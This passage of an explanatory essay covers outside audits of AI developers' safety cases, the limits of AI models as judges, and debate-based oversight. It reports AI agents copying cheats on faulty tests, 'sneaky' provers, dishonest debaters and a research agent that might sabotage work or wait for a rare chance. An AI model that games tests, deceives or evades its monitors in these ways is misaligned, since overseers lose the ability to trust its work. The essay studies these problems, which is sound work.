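| Material | The published case and other public documents | Unredacted drafts, internal critiques and test data |
| Contact | One clarification, then a chance to comment on a draft | Shared message channels, dozens of questions, some interviews |
| Typical finding | A missing definition or an unsupported premise | A wrong or overstated fact |
| Verdict | The case does not justify a release | The risk is low, but parts of the evidence are weak |
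| Known effect | None reported | Anthropic corrected its reports |
| Developer's power over publication | None | Redaction, and in spring 2026 a general veto |

The verdicts differ less than they seem to. Barrett and colleagues judged an argument and did not claim that Gemini was dangerous. METR judged both the argument and the risk. On automated research, it agreed with the company about the risk but found the company's evidence inadequate. A company that reported only the agreement would leave out METR's criticism of its evidence.

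Reviews that rely on private information are harder for others to check. METR dropped some objections because Anthropic privately told it something that isn't in the public report, so readers have to trust METR that this answered the objections. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had less information, but anyone can check nearly all their reasoning.

### Who checks the reviewers?

Most readers can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that each audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels:

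- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of highly capable models.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. The leading developers should reach it soon.
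- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less for granted and to examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The paper describes the two highest levels as infeasible for now. METR's 2025 review, with its single interview, seems to belong at level 1, and the eleven-week assessment closer to level 2. The scale's main benefit would be to stop a company from presenting a level 1 audit as proof that it hid nothing.

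To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties to developers, to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. Several co-authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the rules would apply to their own employers.

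Several American proposals would have states license private verifiers, which would compete to certify AI developers. Supporters say private experts know the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one.

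The idea has still made some progress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

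AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and overlooks a flaw that adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full payout each year. The mistake costs the insurer an average of $1 million a year, whereas a verifier who overlooks the same flaw still collects the fee, at least until something goes wrong. But the insurer would lose no more than $1 billion even if a disaster caused $100 billion in damage, so insurance gives the weakest incentive for the catastrophes that safety cases are mostly about.

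A third option is public inspectors, as in banking. A developer would not choose or pay them and could not dismiss them. They would need expertise that governments often lack, which is why people proposed private verifiers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

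Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It can't veto METR's reports, an improvement on the spring arrangement, but it can require redactions of sensitive information. METR may disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, which is a reasonable aim and arguably good for safety. But in 2025 the redactions were small, and METR judged them justified on balance. A year later METR knew far more, and the public could check a smaller share of what it knew.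 Readers of the new assessment have to take its conclusions largely on trust, much as they would if a solver answered "unsatisfiable" without a certificate.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

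METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge of partiality, because they include findings that Anthropic can't have wanted, such as the miscounted survey and the warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors after an unwelcome report. One possible remedy is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, which may request an outside review of the company's risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

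OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and must disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. There is also a procedure for disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

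Outside reviews vary in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable to outsiders because an evaluator who finds nothing may not have been allowed to look in the right place.

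Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that these terms do not match Anthropic's employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match. Short visits with a limited scope may still suit some questions well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This would at least ensure that each visit ends with a verdict on one of those claims.

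### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary, and the law so far adds little. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the developers do this themselves. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

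The European Commission is the closest thing to a public inspector. It has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer doesn't choose those experts and risks a fine if it refuses them access.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

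## What changes when an AI system is the judge?

Reviewing DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months. An AI model can read the same document in minutes, so reviewers have a reason to give it some of the work. How much they have to trust the model depends on what they ask it to do.

Suppose the payroll company uses an AI model to help check the folder gate. The model could write the proof that the gate's code meets its formula. Lean's kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid, no matter how convincing the model sounds.

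The model could also look for flaws. It might suggest that nobody would notice a wrong salary once the manager had approved it. Somebody can then settle this by asking the payroll staff what they check before payday, and the company loses an hour if the doubt is unfounded.

The company could also ask the model whether the safety case is good enough, and accept the answer. The model is then an AI judge, because its opinion decides the matter and comes with no certificate, so somebody would have to repeat the review to confirm a "yes". Safety depends on the model's judgement only in this role. A classifier that approves an agent's commands in place of a person is also an AI judge, and in Anthropic's experiment it did far better than the people.

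A flaw-finder becomes a judge when people treat its silence as approval. Suppose a model finds 70% of flaws of a certain kind. It will report no real flaw in any of the sound cases, and in 30% of the flawed ones. By the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, its silence has a weight of

$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.3}\approx 0.5.$$

This evidence is about as weak as the planted-write test's evidence for telling a manager who refuses 90% of harmful writes from one who refuses 80%. If the model never finds a certain kind of flaw, its failure to report one is no evidence that the flaw is absent.

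### Searching safety cases for defeaters

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of AI flaw-finding with GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete model. They gave it one claim at a time from two safety cases, without describing the systems. The case for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 103 known defeaters, and the case for a small drone's battery had 20. The model's suggestions fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and missed only 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including bird attacks, which do happen.

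Many of the misses involved an assumption that the claim did not state. For example, one claim about the collider described what happens when a 10 MHz signal disappears. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to watch, since a similar one might confuse the system. The model did not raise this doubt. It also produced far-fetched doubts, such as ones about budgets. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions were useless, which matters because a tool that lists enough doubts will match many of the known ones.

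Later work has therefore looked at how to sort the suggestions. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 171 AI-generated defeaters that two safety experts had scored for how well each explained what was wrong, where, and why. The experts often disagreed. For a cruise-control system, they gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as chance would produce. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the scores the experts agreed on, and it reproduced those scores fairly well. But the scores measure whether a doubt is specific and reasonable, not whether it is true; only the payroll staff, for example, could say whether anyone checks individual salaries.

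In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review and score whole cases, including one for a machine that gives patients painkillers. One model correctly flagged that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" had nothing to support it. But all four sometimes invented details, such as parts of the argument that did not exist. Their average scores were similar, but on individual cases they agreed about as often as chance would predict. The four cases had no answer key, so the study can't show what share of the faults the models missed. One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews for usefulness. The models tested are also well behind today's.

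AI models can raise doubts faster than people can settle them, which makes good records more important. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt. The form records who or what raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, why it matters, and how it was resolved or dismissed. An outsider could then see whether the company dismissed the payday doubt after asking the staff or because the list was too long. The team has tried the form on two cases but has not tested whether it improves reviews.

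### Judging whether a formula matches its text

Lean can't check whether a formula means what its author intended, so that check is a natural job for an AI judge. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations, the result matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only four of the seven rejections of translations that had compiled.

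The human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. One textbook statement says that a set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation of this statement is false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. The AI judges gave the translation 6 and 10, and the people gave it 10, 5 and 2.

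Zhang and colleagues also found that tools can make translations less faithful. When a translating agent could see Lean's error messages, the share of its translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average. Translations that compiled but that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. An agent that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it may also change what the statement means.

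A judge can also fall behind the models it judges. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A second review, by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, classified only four of these as real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was checking its own work, however, and in a trial the review had missed about one error in six. Lean also proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently, and this evidence doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

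### Planting errors

Researchers have tested AI reviewers with planted errors, much as the payroll company tested its manager with planted writes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not catch more errors.

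The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful human reviewer would ask about that. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave twelve systems the altered papers and also clean copies, to measure false alarms. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, though AI models made many of the decisions about what counted as false. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

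Tools helped when they replaced an opinion with something others can check. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. The team's own system, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 47% of the misquoted citations in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%.

These tests used models several releases old, and current ones would presumably catch more. The papers are also not safety cases. Even so, the models' trouble with omissions is worrying, because the worst flaw in the payroll company's case was that nobody checked individual salaries, and missing evidence was among the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found. Giving the model a list of what a safety case should contain would probably help, because it would then have to look for each item.

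### What is a judge's approval worth?

Suppose 30% of safety cases are flawed, and an AI judge catches 80% of the flawed ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 cases, 300 are flawed, and the judge passes 60 of them. It also passes 630 of the 700 sound cases. So among the cases that pass,

$$\frac{60}{60+630}\approx 8.7\%$$

are flawed. That is much better than 30%, but about one approval in twelve is still wrong.

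The company could also require approval from a second judge with the same error rates. If the second judge's errors are independent, it catches 80% of the remaining 60 flawed cases, which leaves 12. If it is the same model with the same instructions and gives the same answers, it catches none. The table also shows a partly independent judge, which is certain to miss half of the 60 and catches 80% of the rest. For simplicity, its errors on sound cases are independent.

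| | Flawed cases passed | Sound cases passed | Flawed share of passed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Identical second judge | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Second judge that shares half the misses | 36 | 567 | 6.0% |
| Independent second judge | 12 | 567 | 2.1% |

What a rejection is worth depends on how common flaws are. Let *e* be the share of cases that are flawed, *m* the share of flawed cases the judge misses, and *f* the share of sound cases it wrongly rejects. Then the share of rejections that are justified is

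$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

In the example, 77% of the judge's rejections are justified. If authors improve until only 3% of cases are flawed, the figure for the same judge falls to 20%. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to explain why so few of GPT-5.2's rejections of the newer models were justified. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the old judge should expect mostly false alarms, and its staff may learn to ignore them.

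The miss rate may also rise, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 judges check answers from 15 models, and found that a judge's success at spotting wrong answers depends strongly on how capable the answering model is. On maths problems, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that the blind spot was largest when a cheap judge checked a capable model, the combination that saves the most money.

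The arithmetic also assumes that nobody tailors a case to the judge. Suppose someone can reword and resubmit a flawed case, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing. After five attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Resubmitting an invalid proof doesn't help, provided the proof checker is sound, because a sound checker never accepts one.

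### Do different models make different mistakes?

The two judges in the example were assumed to make errors independently. Real models' errors are less independent, as were those of the student programs that Knight and Leveson compared.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

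Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers or model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

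Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *SynthAVE* (2026) got a similar figure for a different task, labelling products for online shops, where 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The panel did beat each individual judge on that task. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding an existing judge with new instructions.

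Litvak's results look more encouraging, since pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. The method of combining answers explains the difference. In a vote, one model that detects a flaw is outvoted by eight that miss it, whereas a search for flaws needs only one model to find it, provided that somebody then checks the finding. So the payroll company would probably benefit more from using several different models to find flaws than from having them vote.

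### Do models favour their own work?

An AI judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. This can look like favouritism even if the judge doesn't know who wrote the answer. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% against 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the team controlled for accuracy.

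*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found that models tend to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, and that less similar judges are more useful. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even though the test hid who had written each answer.

Other studies found little or no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text in data on "AI–AI bias". One possible explanation, which seems to be unsettled, is that favouritism mostly appears when the judge has to know the right answer, and matters less when it rates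 behaviour or style.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action more leniently, rating it as less harmful or more correct, when it appears as their own earlier step in the same conversation. Starting a new conversation that contains only the transcript largely avoids this. Merely telling the judge that it wrote the action had little effect. An agent should therefore not assess its own work at the end of a task.

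### When other agents see the verdict

The calculations so far treat each case separately, but a judge's mistake can also affect later work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, although the instructions forbade it. Agents could see what teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

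Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. When a cheat had been wrongly accepted, adding a note that a later audit had reversed the verdict reduced the share of agents that copied it only from 96% to 68%.

The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Every task was a programming problem with a planted fault, so the rates may not carry over to payroll, but it would still be prudent to keep rejected requests where other agents can't read them.

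### Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

If the system being checked is more capable than any available judge, the judge can't work out the answer itself and compare. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The checker's questions depend on random numbers, so a lying prover can't prepare for them.

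Suppose a formula describes the ways past the folder gate and is satisfied only when *x* and *y* are both 1. The polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* is then 1 for each way past and 0 otherwise. Its values for all four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so there is one way past. A dishonest prover claims the total is 0.

1. The checker asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends 2*x* − 1, whose values −1 and 1 add up to 0.
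2. The checker picks a random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 13, so the prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 13. The true value is 7.
3. The checker asks for *g*(7, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The honest answer, 7*y*, would give a total of 7, so the prover sends 13*y*.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 4. The prover's formula gives 52. The checker calculates *g*(7, 4) = 28 and rejects the claim.

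Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover escapes only if one of the random numbers happens to hit a crossing. For a formula with 300 variables, the checker needs 300 rounds of this kind, instead of trying 2³⁰⁰ assignments. (Real protocols calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, and the polynomials can be more complicated.)

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a fast checker can confirm any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. The theorem does not assume that the prover is honest, but it allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real system has. It also requires an exact mathematical claim, so it can't establish whether a payroll manager reads requests carefully.

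**Prover-verifier training.** In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in a game inspired by interactive proofs. A small model learned to judge solutions to school maths problems. A larger model learned to write solutions that the small one would accept, correct ones in an honest role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. After several rounds the judge was harder to fool, and people under time pressure found the honest solutions easier to check. No theorem guarantees that the method works. It also relied on problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have corrected the judge during training.

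**Debate.** Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result, and the change's author traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a single step, which depends on how a library behaves. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

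Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a limited judge can decide very hard questions through debate. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power. In practice, a dishonest debater can answer an easy question with a 100-step argument in which one step is false and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the argument is wrong but has only a 1% chance of challenging the false step. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has occurred in experiments with human debaters.

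In prover-estimator debate, the honest critic no longer has to find the false step. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob can give each step a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't reliably find a probability that is wrong. Her argument needs all 100 steps to be true, so at those probabilities the judge should not accept it.

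Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An honest 100-step argument in which every step is essential may be unstable, because the same estimates of 99% would defeat it. An argument supported by many overlapping tests is more likely to be stable. When only unstable arguments are available, the method rejects true claims along with false ones, which is safer than accepting both.

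The theorem covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" would have a proof that somebody could check step by step, consulting human judgement where necessary. It assumes that this judgement is correct and that the prover's strategy is fixed before the estimator responds, whereas in training both the prover and the estimator would keep changing. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability was faulty. Three researchers, who later became co-authors, found and fixed the error.

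Experiments with simpler forms of debate have been fairly encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than listening to a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat an AI judge answering alone. The debaters' advantage over the judge in these experiments was mostly extra information, which is easier to convey with a quotation than a greater ability to reason would be.

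### A safety case that rests on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what would have to be true for debate to justify trusting an AI system. Its example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest. The argument rests on four claims:

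- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The work can tolerate some errors.

Each claim still has a large gap. Training improves only the behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent could avoid correction by never trying certain moves. The sketch therefore asks for guarantees about what the agent explores, but nobody knows how to provide them. Theorems like the one about prover-estimator debate would support the link between winning and honesty, but they assume that human judgement is right. The company would continue training the agent during use to keep it honest, but an agent that waits for one rare opportunity might show nothing wrong until then.

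Debate is expected to produce honesty most of the time, but not in every case, so the argument applies only where occasional errors are acceptable. A research programme can often tolerate a few false results because later experiments may expose them, but many harmful writes would ruin a payroll folder unless somebody noticed and reversed them.

The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes AI developers because they tend to write safety cases after training. That criticism applies less here, because the argument begins with how the developer trains the agent and continues while the agent is in use.
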